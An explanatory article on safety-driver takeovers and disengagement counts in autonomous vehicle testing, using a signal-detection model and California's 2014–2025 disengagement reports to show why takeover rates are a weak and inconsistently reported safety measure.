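# Safety-driver takeovers as evidence about what autonomous systems get wrong

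## What a takeover is and what it might show

When a company tests a self-driving car on public roads, a trained safety driver usually sits behind the wheel, watches the car drive, and can take control at any moment. Companies also call this person a test driver or vehicle operator. A takeover is any time a human takes control from the driving system, whatever the reason. Companies log takeovers, and engineers search the logs for faults. Outsiders have used takeovers to rank companies, largely because California required firms to report many of them every year until it dropped the rule in April 2026.

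*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes an ordinary, hypothetical takeover. A car built by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, is driving itself with another vehicle behind it. The Waymo car detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk and begins to slow. The safety driver judges that the pedestrian is not trying to cross, switches off automated driving and brings the car back to its earlier speed. The vehicle behind never has to brake. If the safety driver had not intervened, the car would have slowed considerably and then continued.

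Takeover logs vary by company. *Developing IncidentUIdroid* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020), a student project at the chip maker Nvidia, describes the steps for Nvidia's test cars. The driving software detects that the human has taken control, and a recorder stores the time. A survey then appears on a screen in the car. Someone on board, usually a co-pilot, enters the cause (the options include "End of Drive" and "Safety Issue"), the car's position, and how uncomfortable the moment was, front to back and side to side. The car cannot drive itself again until that person submits the form. Waymo also keeps the car's position, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, along with what its sensors recorded.

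A log can hold a physical trace of what the car did and a short human explanation of why somebody stepped in. In the crosswalk example, the trace would show the car slowing and the pedestrian staying put. A reader could not tell from the trace whether slowing was a mistake, since a careful driver might also slow for someone who could step out.

### The system and the person watching it

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that engineers and regulators commonly cite. It starts from the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The task excludes choosing the destination and departure time. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware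 and software that can together perform the whole task on a sustained basis.

The standard has six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, but the human is still driving because they must supervise throughout. From Level 3 upwards the system counts as an ADS. A Level 3 system does all the driving but may ask a human to take over, and that human must be ready. A Level 4 system doesn't need a ready human because it can bring the car to a stable stop by itself if something breaks. A Level 5 system does the same, with no limits on where or when it can drive.

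A system below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developers designed it to drive in. The ODD of the Waymo cars that Schwall and colleagues studied was part of metropolitan Phoenix, on roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, day or night, except in heavy rain or dust storms. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the level and the ODD together as a developer's promise to the public about what a feature can do.

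A Level 4 car with a safety driver in it is therefore a slightly odd object. By design it needs nobody, and the human is there because the developer does not yet trust the design. At Waymo, as Schwall and colleagues describe the job, safety drivers do not navigate, plan a path or work the controls. They monitor the system and its surroundings and prepare to take over if a conflict develops. (Nvidia's cars were Level 2, so their drivers had to supervise in any case.)

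Most reports use the word "disengagement", which means the switching off of autonomous mode by a human or the system. It is not quite a synonym for takeover. Staff who shut down the ADS of an empty driverless car at the end of its shift have disengaged it, but nobody has taken over any driving. Schwall and colleagues count every disengagement, whereas California's rule covered only those that followed a detected failure or were required for safe operation. Outsiders have ranked companies by miles per disengagement, which is autonomous miles driven divided by reported disengagements and therefore depends on the definition used.

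### Who starts a takeover

A takeover is driver-initiated when the human chooses to step in, as at the crosswalk, and system-initiated when the system detects a fault and hands over control. In an example from SAE International, a Level 3 car's radar fails, and the car alerts the human, slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds so that the human can take over in an orderly way.

System-initiated takeovers are often less serious than they sound. Brad Templeton explains in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* that driving software constantly runs diagnostic tests. When a test fails, other code usually deals with the problem and the drive continues safely. During road testing, though, developers prefer to hand control to the human first and look into the warning afterwards. The number of such takeovers depends partly on how sensitive the engineers have made the alarms.

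A driver's takeover threshold is the level of perceived risk at which that driver, under given instructions, takes control. A log of takeovers alone would miss unpleasant or strange moments that fell below this threshold. Nvidia's cars had a green dashboard button that the co-pilot could press to record them.

In remote assistance, a person gives the car information but the ADS does all the driving, so there is no takeover. For example, a car with no driver on board stops for an object in its lane that looks too big to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to go ahead. If the worker steered and braked the car instead, SAE International would call it remote driving, and that does count as a takeover.

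### Four things a takeover may indicate

A takeover may point to a technical fault. SAE International uses the term "system failure" only for a malfunction that stops a system from reliably doing its part of the driving as its designers intended. Examples include a dead camera or a crashed computing module. Takeovers caused by faults are the easiest to interpret because engineers can often find the broken part.

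A takeover may also point to behaviour that works as built but that a human judges wrong. The research organisation RAND noted in its 2018 framework for measuring safety that a system can meet its design specification and still cause harm. Engineers have separate standards for malfunctions in a car's electronics (ISO 26262) and for unsafe behaviour when nothing has malfunctioned (ISO 21448).

"Misalignment" here means that the system works as built but departs from what a competent human driver judges right. One example is the car that brakes for a pedestrian who is not crossing. Its sensors detected a real person, its software applied a sensible rule, and its brakes worked, but a competent driver would have kept going. A car can also show too little caution. Suppose it is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic when a gap opens. The turn would be legal, and the software calculates that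 the car will clear the junction with a little time to spare. Most people would wait for the next gap, and the safety driver brakes as the car starts to move. There probably would have been no crash, though the turn might have frightened an oncoming driver.

The law does not settle such cases. RAND uses "roadmanship" for driving that creates no hazards and responds well to hazards made by others, whether or not each move is strictly legal, and points out that crossing an unbroken line is sometimes the safest thing to do. The safety driver's judgment does not automatically settle them either, because the definition of misalignment uses a competent driver as the standard, and the person in the seat may fall short of it on a given day.

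A takeover may therefore reflect human caution or human error rather than anything about the system. Templeton writes that safety drivers learn to take over if they feel at all uncomfortable, so they often do it when there is no need. They can also misread a scene. At the crosswalk, the safety driver was less cautious than the system, and if the pedestrian had stepped off the kerb, the same takeover would have been a serious mistake.

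Finally, a takeover may be a planned part of the test, as when the drive ends or the route leaves the ODD. These routine takeovers help explain why Schwall and colleagues can say that only "a tiny fraction" of all Waymo's disengagements, a term they define broadly, were related to safety.

One event can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, a sensor fault may make the car drift slightly, and a startled driver may then turn the wheel much too far. The forms people fill in do not always distinguish these causes, because "Safety Issue" could equally describe a dead camera, a badly judged left turn or a nervous driver.

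Takeovers can also be classified by what would have happened without them. A necessary takeover prevents a collision, a near miss or a traffic violation. A precautionary takeover comes from doubt, discomfort or courtesy, when nothing bad would have followed. The crosswalk case is probably precautionary, though the word is an awkward fit for a driver who sped up. A missed takeover is a situation in which the human should have intervened but did not, so no takeover appears in the log. To distinguish necessary takeovers from precautionary ones, companies use counterfactual simulation, which estimates what would have happened had the human not intervened. Templeton lists several results a simulation can show between a false alarm and a crash, such as trouble caused by another driver, a car that hesitates and holds up traffic, or a car that weaves out of its lane when nothing is alongside. A count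 of avoided collisions would miss the weaving, which is dangerous even when it has no consequence.

### Why count takeovers at all

Crashes are rare relative to the distance people drive, and deaths are far rarer, so counting crashes is not an easy alternative to interpreting takeovers, which can mean many things. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far a fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse than the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles recorded on American roads in 2013.

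Write R for the chance of getting through a single mile without a fatality. The chance of getting through n miles is then Rⁿ. If a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record over n miles, then a clean record over that distance is evidence, at the 95% level, that the fleet is no deadlier. With C for the confidence level, the formula is

C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

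Putting in C = 0.95 and R = 0.9999999891 gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

This is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. Showing with 95% confidence and 80% statistical power that the fleet's fatality rate is 20% lower than the human rate would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same hundred cars. Less serious harms take fewer miles to test. The human rate is 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough to show that the fleet matches it. Even that would be hard to achieve. By 2015 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles and been in 11 crashes, though most were too minor to require a report to the state.

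Larger fleets have reduced the problem but not removed it. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), all the companies testing in the state drove a combined total of just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. At that pace, they would need about thirty years to drive 275 million miles. The figure excludes commercial service under deployment permits, so total driving is higher, but a developer has to find out whether a car is ready for that service before offering it. Developers also change the software during testing, and each new version makes the miles driven by older ones weaker evidence about the current car.

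Takeovers happen much more often than crashes. Waymo reported about 11,000 miles per disengagement in the year Templeton discusses, under California's narrow definition, which is roughly 90 disengagements in a million miles. Over the same distance, human drivers would have about two reported crashes and, on average, about 0.01 deaths. Safety researchers call crashes a lagging measure, because they record harm already done, and takeovers a leading measure, because they may warn of harm to come. A leading measure can provide enough events to study in months instead of decades, but it is useful only if it is connected to the harm.

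### Validity and reliability

A measure is valid if it tracks what it is meant to track. It is reliable if different recorders measuring the same thing get the same result. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid, and repeated weighing will not reveal the error.

The number of takeovers depends on the drivers and their instructions as well as on the software. Suppose two companies run identical software on identical streets, but one tells its drivers to take over at the first unease and the other tells them to wait for clear danger. The first company will log more takeovers. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018), a short commentary, calls disengagements an imperfect measure because drivers differ in their aversion to risk and companies instruct them differently.

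Common instructions would help with that, but they would not make the count valid. A car could cause frequent takeovers by hesitating at junctions, which annoys people but rarely hurts them, while its one lethal fault appears too seldom or too suddenly for a driver to catch. The count can also fall for reasons that don't make the car safer. If it serves as a safety score, drivers may try to take over as rarely as possible, as RAND warned in its framework. As the system improves, drivers also get less practice and their attention wanders more.

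A takeover count may be a perfectly good record of how often certain drivers took over from certain software, but it is a weak proxy for crash risk. RAND rated an example in which testers count disengagements per scenario on a closed course, and gave it low marks for validity and medium marks for reliability. RAND did think the count could be informative at one stage, a formal demonstration before commercial launch, with the software held stable and the car kept inside its operational design domain (ODD), but no such stage existed in 2018.

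## When a takeover is evidence of an error: a model

Signal detection theory describes exactly how a takeover count depends on the driver and the road as well as on the software. The theory covers anyone who must decide from noisy evidence whether a signal is present, such as a radar operator looking for aircraft or a radiologist looking for a tumour. It distinguishes between how well observers can tell a signal from noise and how much evidence they require before reporting one. For example, a sentry on a front line will report sounds that they would ignore in peacetime, even though their hearing is the same.

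For a safety driver, the signal is a situation that the car is about to get wrong. The driver can't see the coming error directly, so they form an impression of risk from what they can see, such as a gap closing or a car that hasn't started to brake. If the impression is stronger than their takeover threshold, they take control.

### Four outcomes and one formula

In this model, an encounter is hazardous if a takeover is necessary and benign if the car would handle it without one. In either case the driver may or may not take over, which gives four possible outcomes.

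| | Driver takes over | Driver does not take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous encounter** | Hit (a necessary takeover) | Miss (a missed takeover) |
| **Benign encounter** | False alarm (a precautionary takeover) | Correct rejection |

"False alarm" is the theory's term and implies no blame. A driver who brakes for a child near the kerb may be acting wisely on what they can see, even if the car would have stopped on its own.

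Only hits and false alarms reach a takeover log. Over some fixed distance, let h be the number of hazardous encounters and b the number of benign ones that look doubtful enough to make a driver consider stepping in. H is the hit rate, the share of hazardous encounters in which the driver takes over. F is the false-alarm rate, the same share for benign encounters. The expected number of takeovers is then

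T = (h × H) + (b × F)

and the probability that a given takeover was necessary is

P(necessary | takeover) = (h × H) / [(h × H) + (b × F)].

Since b is normally far larger than h, even a small false-alarm rate can fill the log with unnecessary takeovers. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* similarly shows that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings.

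Robotics researchers have built more detailed versions of this model. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, wanted to predict when a person supervising a robot will intervene. They give the probability as

Φ(value of the human's action − expected value of the robot's action − c).

An action's value is how well things are likely to go after it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The term c is the effort of intervening, which acts as a threshold. The values reflect the stakes, so a person is more likely to stop a robot arm heading for a glass jar than one heading for a plastic jar. In their simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık adjusted c to keep interventions below 30% of the record.

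### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In 10,000 miles, a car meets 1,000 benign but ambiguous situations and 1 hazardous one. The driver's impression of risk varies between encounters, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for benign encounters and 3 for hazardous ones. The distance between those averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well an observer can tell the two kinds of encounter apart. A driver with a d′ of 3 is a good judge, and with a threshold halfway between the averages would be right about 93% of the time in either kind.

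Suppose a cautious driver takes over whenever the impression exceeds 2. This driver takes over in 2.28% of benign encounters and 84% of hazardous ones, which gives about 22.75 false alarms and 0.84 hits, or about 23.6 takeovers in total. A more relaxed driver with the same d′ waits until the impression exceeds 3. False alarms drop to 1.35 and hits to 0.5, for a total of about 1.85 takeovers.

| | Cautious driver (threshold 2) | Relaxed driver (threshold 3) |
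|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per 10,000 miles | 23.6 | 1.85 |
| Miles per takeover | 424 | 5,400 |
| Share of takeovers that were necessary | 3.6% | 27% |
| Share of hazards missed | 16% | 50% |
| Miles per missed hazard | 63,000 | 20,000 |

The software and the roads are the same in both columns, but the software looks about 13 times better under the driver who supervises it less well. Auditing the log might not reveal this. A reviewer who checked every takeover would find that 27% of the relaxed driver's takeovers were necessary, compared with 3.6% of the cautious driver's, and might well conclude that the relaxed driver has better judgement.

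Either threshold could be a rational choice. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best policy is to take over whenever

p(impression | hazardous) / p(impression | benign) > (b / h) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The ratio on the left is about 4.5 at an impression of 2 and about 90 at an impression of 3, and b/h is 1,000. A threshold of 2 therefore suits someone who thinks a missed hazard is about 220 times as bad as a needless takeover, while a threshold of 3 suits someone who thinks it is about 11 times as bad. The first valuation seems much closer to what the public would want when pedestrians are nearby, and it is the one that produces the unflattering number.

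### What the count cannot separate

The formula for T relates one observed quantity to four unknown ones. A company that logs 1.85 takeovers per 10,000 miles might employ the relaxed driver, or it might employ the cautious driver on easy roads, with 44 ambiguous situations and one hazard. The cautious driver would also produce almost the same count with 81 ambiguous situations and no hazards, or with 7 ambiguous situations and two hazards. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More driving would make the estimate of the takeover rate more precise but still leave the hazard rate unknown.

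Even with the same driver and roads, changes in the takeover count can be a poor guide to changes in safety. With the cautious driver, a software update that doubled the hazards from one to two would raise the expected count only from 23.6 to 24.4. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about five in either direction. Suppose a different update only makes the car smoother, so that it brakes less often for pedestrians who are staying on the pavement, and this halves the number of ambiguous situations. The count would drop to about 12 with the hazard still there. Developers are right to want this improvement, but a regulator would be wrong to treat the drop as a safety gain.

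A downward trend in failures also does not mean that every update was an improvement, and the latest update is the one that matters before a launch. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, discuss software reliability growth models, which are statistical curves for how failures become rarer as developers fix faults. They had fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's published disengagements and found them useful for planning further tests, but they argue against using them to decide whether a car is safe. If the latest update made the car much worse, the model would keep predicting improvement until the next failures occurred.

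A takeover is also poor evidence about which part of the system to fix. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a takeover for bad route planning may result from a fault in the planning software or from inaccurate sensor data that the planner used correctly.

### Thresholds move with the hazards

The worked example treats each driver's threshold as fixed. Experiments on spotting road hazards suggest that people raise their thresholds when hazards become rare.

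In the main experiment of *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), sixteen licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each contained a hazard needing an immediate response. Half the clips did in one session, and 4% did in the other. When hazards were common, participants missed 18.2% of them and gave false alarms on 8.6% of the safe clips. When hazards were rare, misses rose to 39.7% and false alarms fell to 1.4%. Their sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly (2.31 and 2.53), so they could still tell the two kinds of clip apart, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a hazard when hazards were rare.

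Putting these results into the takeover formula shows how large the effect is. Participants reported about 45 hazards per 100 clips in the first session and just under 4 in the second. Had they kept their original threshold, they would have reported about 12 in the second session. The change in the clips therefore accounts for the drop from 45 to 12, and the change in the participants' threshold accounts for the rest.

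The effect depended heavily on feedback. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling participants after each clip whether they had been right, the miss rate barely differed between common and rare hazards (23.6% and 26.6%). Drivers on real roads get some feedback, and much of it comes from realizing that they hadn't needed to brake, which teaches them to wait. Warning participants about the effect made no significant difference. In a version with even rarer hazards, participants missed 36.6% of hazards when one clip in ten contained one and 56.9% when one in a hundred did.

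Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the data and found that even for the most dangerous quarter of the hazards, participants who got full feedback missed at least twice as many when hazards were rare. These participants watched clips on a computer with nothing at stake, and a safety driver sees much more than a third of a second of road. The direction of the effect still matters when interpreting takeover counts. As software improves, hazards become rarer and the safety driver becomes slower to act, and both changes lower the count.

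Trust has a similar effect. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that disengagement rates may decline as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the system hasn't changed. In the invented example, a cautious driver whose threshold drifted from 2 to 2.5 would go from 23.6 takeovers to about 7 and would miss 31% of hazards instead of 16%. If the driver's attention also wanders as the software improves, d′ falls, which means the driver becomes worse at telling hazards from safe situations.

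### Disagreement and error

A takeover shows that a human and a machine disagreed, or at least that the human expected to disagree. Fridman, Ding and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether disagreement between two machines could predict takeovers (*Arguing Machines*, 2017). They recorded 420 hours of driving by Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in 16 cars, and trained a separate neural network to steer from video of the road ahead. At each moment they compared the network's proposed steering angle with Autopilot's, and added up the differences over one second. A large total predicted that Autopilot would disengage within the next five seconds, whether the driver or the system started it, and the predictions were 90.4% accurate.

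That figure comes from a test set with equal numbers of windows from just before disengagements and from ordinary driving. On a real road, windows from just before disengagements are much rarer. The recordings contain 6,500 disengagements, and the six seconds that the researchers assigned to each add up to about 2.6% of the driving time. If the method errs about 9.6% of the time on both kinds of window, only about one alarm in five would come just before a disengagement.

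The larger difficulty is that the method predicts disengagements, and Fridman and colleagues treated all 6,500 of them as situations that a human handled better, so they had no independent check on who was right. They did have one in another part of their paper, where they ran two image-recognition networks on 50,000 photographs whose contents were known. The networks disagreed on 11,645 photographs, and the main network was right in 38% of those cases. The published error rates imply that the second network was right in about 21%, and that both were wrong in different ways in the remaining 41%. The comparison also failed to flag 42% of the main network's mistakes, because the second network had made the same ones.

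Zhao and colleagues describe shared mistakes on the road, in which neither the car nor the driver recognises a dangerous situation and it ends harmlessly through luck. Nobody takes over, so these situations don't appear in a takeover log. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* observes that people in ordinary driving constantly fail to look at things they should be watching, and mostly get away with it. The hazards missing from a log are also unlikely to be a random sample, because low sun or a pedestrian in dark clothes can defeat both a camera and a human eye.

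*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) studies decisions outside driving in which a language model scores several aspects of a case and a human can check only some of them. One rule is to send the human the aspects on which the two are likely to disagree most. The paper points out that this rule can pick an aspect on which they differ greatly even though neither score is related to the outcome. Rules that also weighed how well each aspect predicted the outcome did consistently better. By the same reasoning, a frequent cause of takeovers may have little to do with crashes.

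A driver may even take over to prevent something the car was never going to do. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, the human decides before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what the human believes the robot will do. Safety drivers are often in this position, because waiting to see whether the car will brake uses up the time they need to brake themselves.

A takeover in Mountain View, California, ended in a crash in October 2018. According to Waymo's collision report (2018), one of its cars was driving itself at about 21 miles per hour when a car to its left began moving into its lane to get around a box truck. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to change lanes to the right. Waymo's *the very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) explains that the driver did not see a motorcyclist who had just moved into that lane to pass. The car's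 rear bumper hit the motorcycle, injuring the rider. Digital Trends quoted Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, as saying that the system had been tracking the motorcycle all along. In the company's simulation, the car slowed, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided a collision.

Waymo ran the simulation itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the simulation was right, the takeover was a false alarm, because a car did cut in but the system would have handled it. The takeover also caused the injury. A model that treats false alarms as harmless leaves out the risk of the takeover itself.

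Safety drivers also take over from human drivers. Vay, a German company, has people drive cars remotely using video from cameras on the vehicle, and a safety driver sits in the car during their training. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, counted 183 takeovers from 25 trainees over 14,292 kilometres in Las Vegas, or about one every 78 kilometres. All the trainees had held driving licences for at least two years, and the count includes only takeovers that the researchers attributed to the trainee's driving. Driving remotely is harder than driving from inside the car, so the rate is not a benchmark for ordinary driving, but it shows that a trained observer will regularly overrule a licensed driver.

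Takeovers became much less frequent over each trainee's first 400 kilometres, which Hans and Adamy interpret as learning. Learning probably explains most of the decline, but under the formula, part of it could also have come from safety drivers relaxing as they got to know their trainees.

### Reasons other than risk

The model assumes that drivers respond to risk and that they do so moment by moment, but neither is quite true. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users described switching off the automation because they enjoyed driving, because the car's behaviour embarrassed or frustrated them, or because they guessed it was annoying other people on the road. These users were driving their own cars, and a trained safety driver has less freedom to take over for fun, but embarrassment at a car that blocks a junction could affect either group. In the formula,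 such takeovers raise the false-alarm rate without any change in perceived danger.

In the model from *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of people correcting robots, a person tends to intervene when the robot has made too little progress over the last several steps, even if its current action is tolerable. The researchers ranked six learning algorithms using simulated humans who followed this rule, then compared the ranking with one based on real people. The progress rule produced a ranking closer to the real one than a rule based on how bad the robot's current action was. If safety drivers behave similarly, that would help explain why they take over from cars that merely hesitate.

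### Data that would separate the factors

Driver thresholds are probably the easiest of the unknowns to measure. A company can show the same recorded encounters to all its safety drivers and compare their answers. Song and Wolfe did the equivalent with the 1,376 hazard clips, each of which 48 drivers had scored from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous). They used the median score as a clip's hazard level and found the level at which participants in the earlier experiments were equally likely to report a hazard or not. With full feedback, making hazards rare raised that level by 0.30. The same method could show that one safety driver steps in much earlier than another, though a threshold measured at a desk may differ from the one a driver uses in traffic.

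If a company randomly assigns drivers and routes to software versions, cautious drivers and hard roads will be spread evenly across versions, given enough drives. A difference in takeover rates then comes from the software. The drivers should not know which version they have, or they may relax with the one they believe is better. Even so, the version with fewer takeovers might only drive more smoothly, without making fewer errors.

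To find out whether a system is safer, someone has to sort its takeovers. Simulated replays can estimate which were necessary, and human raters can judge causes. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a small example from a field test that compared two controllers for a slow-moving vehicle. The rater classified all seven takeovers without knowing which controller was running, which run it was or the time on the clock, so expectations about the controllers could not have influenced the labels. Four takeovers were due to planning errors, two under each controller, two had external causes, and one came from an out-of-date command. Seven takeovers are too few to show which controller is better.

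Sorting takeovers by whether they were necessary still leaves out the errors the driver missed. In the invented example, a perfect replay would find 0.84 necessary takeovers per 10,000 miles under the cautious driver and 0.5 under the relaxed one, so the same software would still look safer with the driver who misses more errors. Estimating the hit and false-alarm rates requires records of situations in which nobody took over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) used such records to test an alarm meant to predict takeovers. It compared 308 disengagements with 1,268 uneventful periods, in which a car was closing on something ahead but the driver left the automation on. The researchers needed the uneventful periods to calculate the alarm's false-alarm rate. At one setting, the alarm caught 33% of the disengagements and went off in 2.3% of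 the uneventful periods. At a looser setting, it caught 57% and went off in 10%.

Together, these kinds of data are enough to calculate the true hazard rate in the invented example. Replays show 0.84 necessary takeovers per 10,000 miles under the cautious driver, whose hit rate is 84%, and 0.5 under the relaxed driver, whose hit rate is 50%. Dividing the necessary takeovers by the hit rate gives the true figure of one hazard per 10,000 miles for both drivers. At that rate, a company would have to drive about a million miles on one version of the software to meet a hundred hazards.

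## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2025

The largest public record of takeovers comes from California. From 2014, every company testing self-driving cars on the state's public roads had to report its disengagements each year to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which published the reports. Boggs's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Harnessing Crash and Disengagement Data to Analyze the Safety Performances of Automated Vehicles*, describes California as the only state that made companies share their crashes, disengagements and autonomous miles. By November 2018, the reports listed 159,840 disengagements over about 3.7 million miles.

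Companies disagreed about which takeovers they had to report to California, and a change of counting method could alter a company's reported rate by a factor of hundreds or more. These inconsistencies limit what the reports can show about what self-driving cars get wrong, despite the amount of data.

### What the rule asked for

Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when a failure of the autonomous technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to switch off autonomous mode and take "immediate manual control". In a driverless car, a deactivation also counted when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

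Reports covered the twelve months to 30 November and were due on 1 January. For each disengagement, the company had to give the type of road, whether a driver was present, who or what started it (the ADS, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger), and what caused it, in language a non-technical person could follow. It also had to list each car's autonomous miles by month. A company's first report ran from the day it got its permit to 30 November of the following year, so it could cover nearly two years. Companies did not have to report the instructions given to drivers, the software version or the number of difficult situations the cars met.

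What companies had to report depended greatly on the meaning of "requires". Suppose a driver brakes for a child near the kerb when the car would have stopped anyway. The company should report the takeover if safety required it based on what the driver could see, but can leave it out if the test is what would have happened without it. The cautious driver in the invented example would score 424 miles per disengagement on the first reading and about 12,000 on the second.

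The California DMV's statements did not settle which disengagements companies had to report. Google, whose car project became Waymo in December 2016, quoted the DMV in its 2015 report as saying that companies need not report routine disengagements. In the 2026 *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new regulations, the DMV described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The two accounts are incompatible, and the text of section 227.50 fits Google's quotation better, since a definition with two conditions would be pointless if every deactivation counted. The DMV was also explaining in 2026 why it had dropped the requirement, and it described the old rule to contrast it with a narrower replacement. In a press release that February, the DMV had given a third description, in which safety drivers took control because of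 technology failures "or other concerns".

### What the reports never covered

The same press release lists the driving that companies could leave out: private roads, other states, simulation, any system below Level 3, and all operations under a deployment permit. The deployment exemption mattered more as the industry matured, because companies no longer had to report their best-proven driving once it moved from testing into service. A 2024 bill in the California Legislature, *CA AB3061*, would have required disengagement reports for deployed vehicles too. The exemption was still in place when the DMV released the last reports.

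The other gaps gave companies some choice about what the public saw. Harris recounts in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, a review of the 2016 filings, that Uber gave up a pilot in San Francisco rather than apply for a testing permit. It kept testing in Arizona and Pennsylvania, which did not require disengagement reports. Honda and Volkswagen held California permits but drove no autonomous miles on the state's public roads that year, preferring private courses or other states. Tesla also did much of its testing elsewhere and collected data from customers' cars running Autopilot, a Level 2 system that the rule did not cover.

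### How companies counted

*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that each company had its own definition of a reportable takeover. The definitions differed from the start. The table below gives figures for September 2014 to November 2016 for six of the twelve companies covered in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018), a study by computer engineers at the University of Illinois.

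| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | How the company labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Google) | 1,060,200 | 464 | 2,285 | Half system-initiated |
| Volkswagen | 14,946 | 260 | 57 | All system-initiated |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 135 | 41 | 54% system-initiated |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 3.0 | 98% system-initiated |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,412 | 1,360 | 1.8 | 47% system-initiated |
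| Bosch | 1,918 | 2,067 | 0.9 | All planned tests |

Waymo's figure is about 2,500 times Bosch's. Some of that gap is surely real, since Waymo had far more experience than anybody else. But Waymo's drivers took over many thousands of times a year, according to Harris. The company reported a takeover only if a simulated replay showed that the car would otherwise have done something unsafe. Bosch labelled every disengagement it reported as a planned test. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that Bosch had planned the tests but the disengagements during them had happened naturally. They say the same of Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, which used the same label.

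Volkswagen reported no driver-initiated disengagements. Its drivers are unlikely to have gone nearly 15,000 miles without ever choosing to take the wheel, so Volkswagen probably counted only the times its system signaled them to take over. If so, its 57 miles per disengagement can't be compared directly with Nissan's 41.

Companies also drove for different purposes. Tesla reported no disengagements for 2015 and 182 for 2016, nearly all of them in four cars over one long weekend in October. Harris suggests the company may have been filming a promotional video. Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Ford each drove less than 1,000 miles that year. Bryant Walker Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, told Harris that few miles and many disengagements suggest engineers occasionally taking a car out to collect data for a particular project. Engineers who deliberately provoke a known fault will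 also have a high disengagement rate.

The written descriptions are just as uneven. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) quotes examples from several companies. EasyMile, which builds driverless shuttles, described software detecting a collision hazard ahead and triggering an emergency stop. Volkswagen wrote "Planner not ready", and Tesla wrote "Follower Output Invalid", which few non-technical readers would understand. Uber's entry was "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", which doesn't make clear whether anything went wrong. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) found that each company generally wrote from its own template. Ward also describes other researchers who tried to build simulated test scenarios from the reports and found the entries repetitive and often not detailed enough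 to reconstruct what had happened.

The early disengagements were hard to count because companies filed reports in whatever format they liked until the DMV introduced a standard template in 2018. Researchers had to extract the text from scanned pages. For the year to November 2016, Harris counted 2,578 disengagements and Banerjee and colleagues counted 2,432. One Volkswagen entry listed a driver's reaction time of nearly four hours, which Banerjee and colleagues suspected was a mistake.

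### Apple's two counts

Apple's reports show how a change of definition could affect a single company's figures. In early 2019, the DMV's data appeared to show that Apple had the worst self-driving cars in California, with 69,510 disengagements in the year to November 2018, or one every 1.1 miles. The DMV then released a letter from Jamie Waydo, a senior director of engineering at Apple, explaining how the company had counted them.

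According to AppleInsider, a news site about Apple, the company told its drivers to take over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities, such as a construction zone, an approaching emergency vehicle or an unexpected object near the road. Drivers could also take over whenever they thought it necessary. The software monitored itself and returned control to the driver after any error, such as failing to track an object, failing to find a path or receiving a message too late. Until June 2018 Apple reported all of these disengagements. From July it reported only "important" ones, those that might have led to a safety-related event or a breach of the rules of the road.

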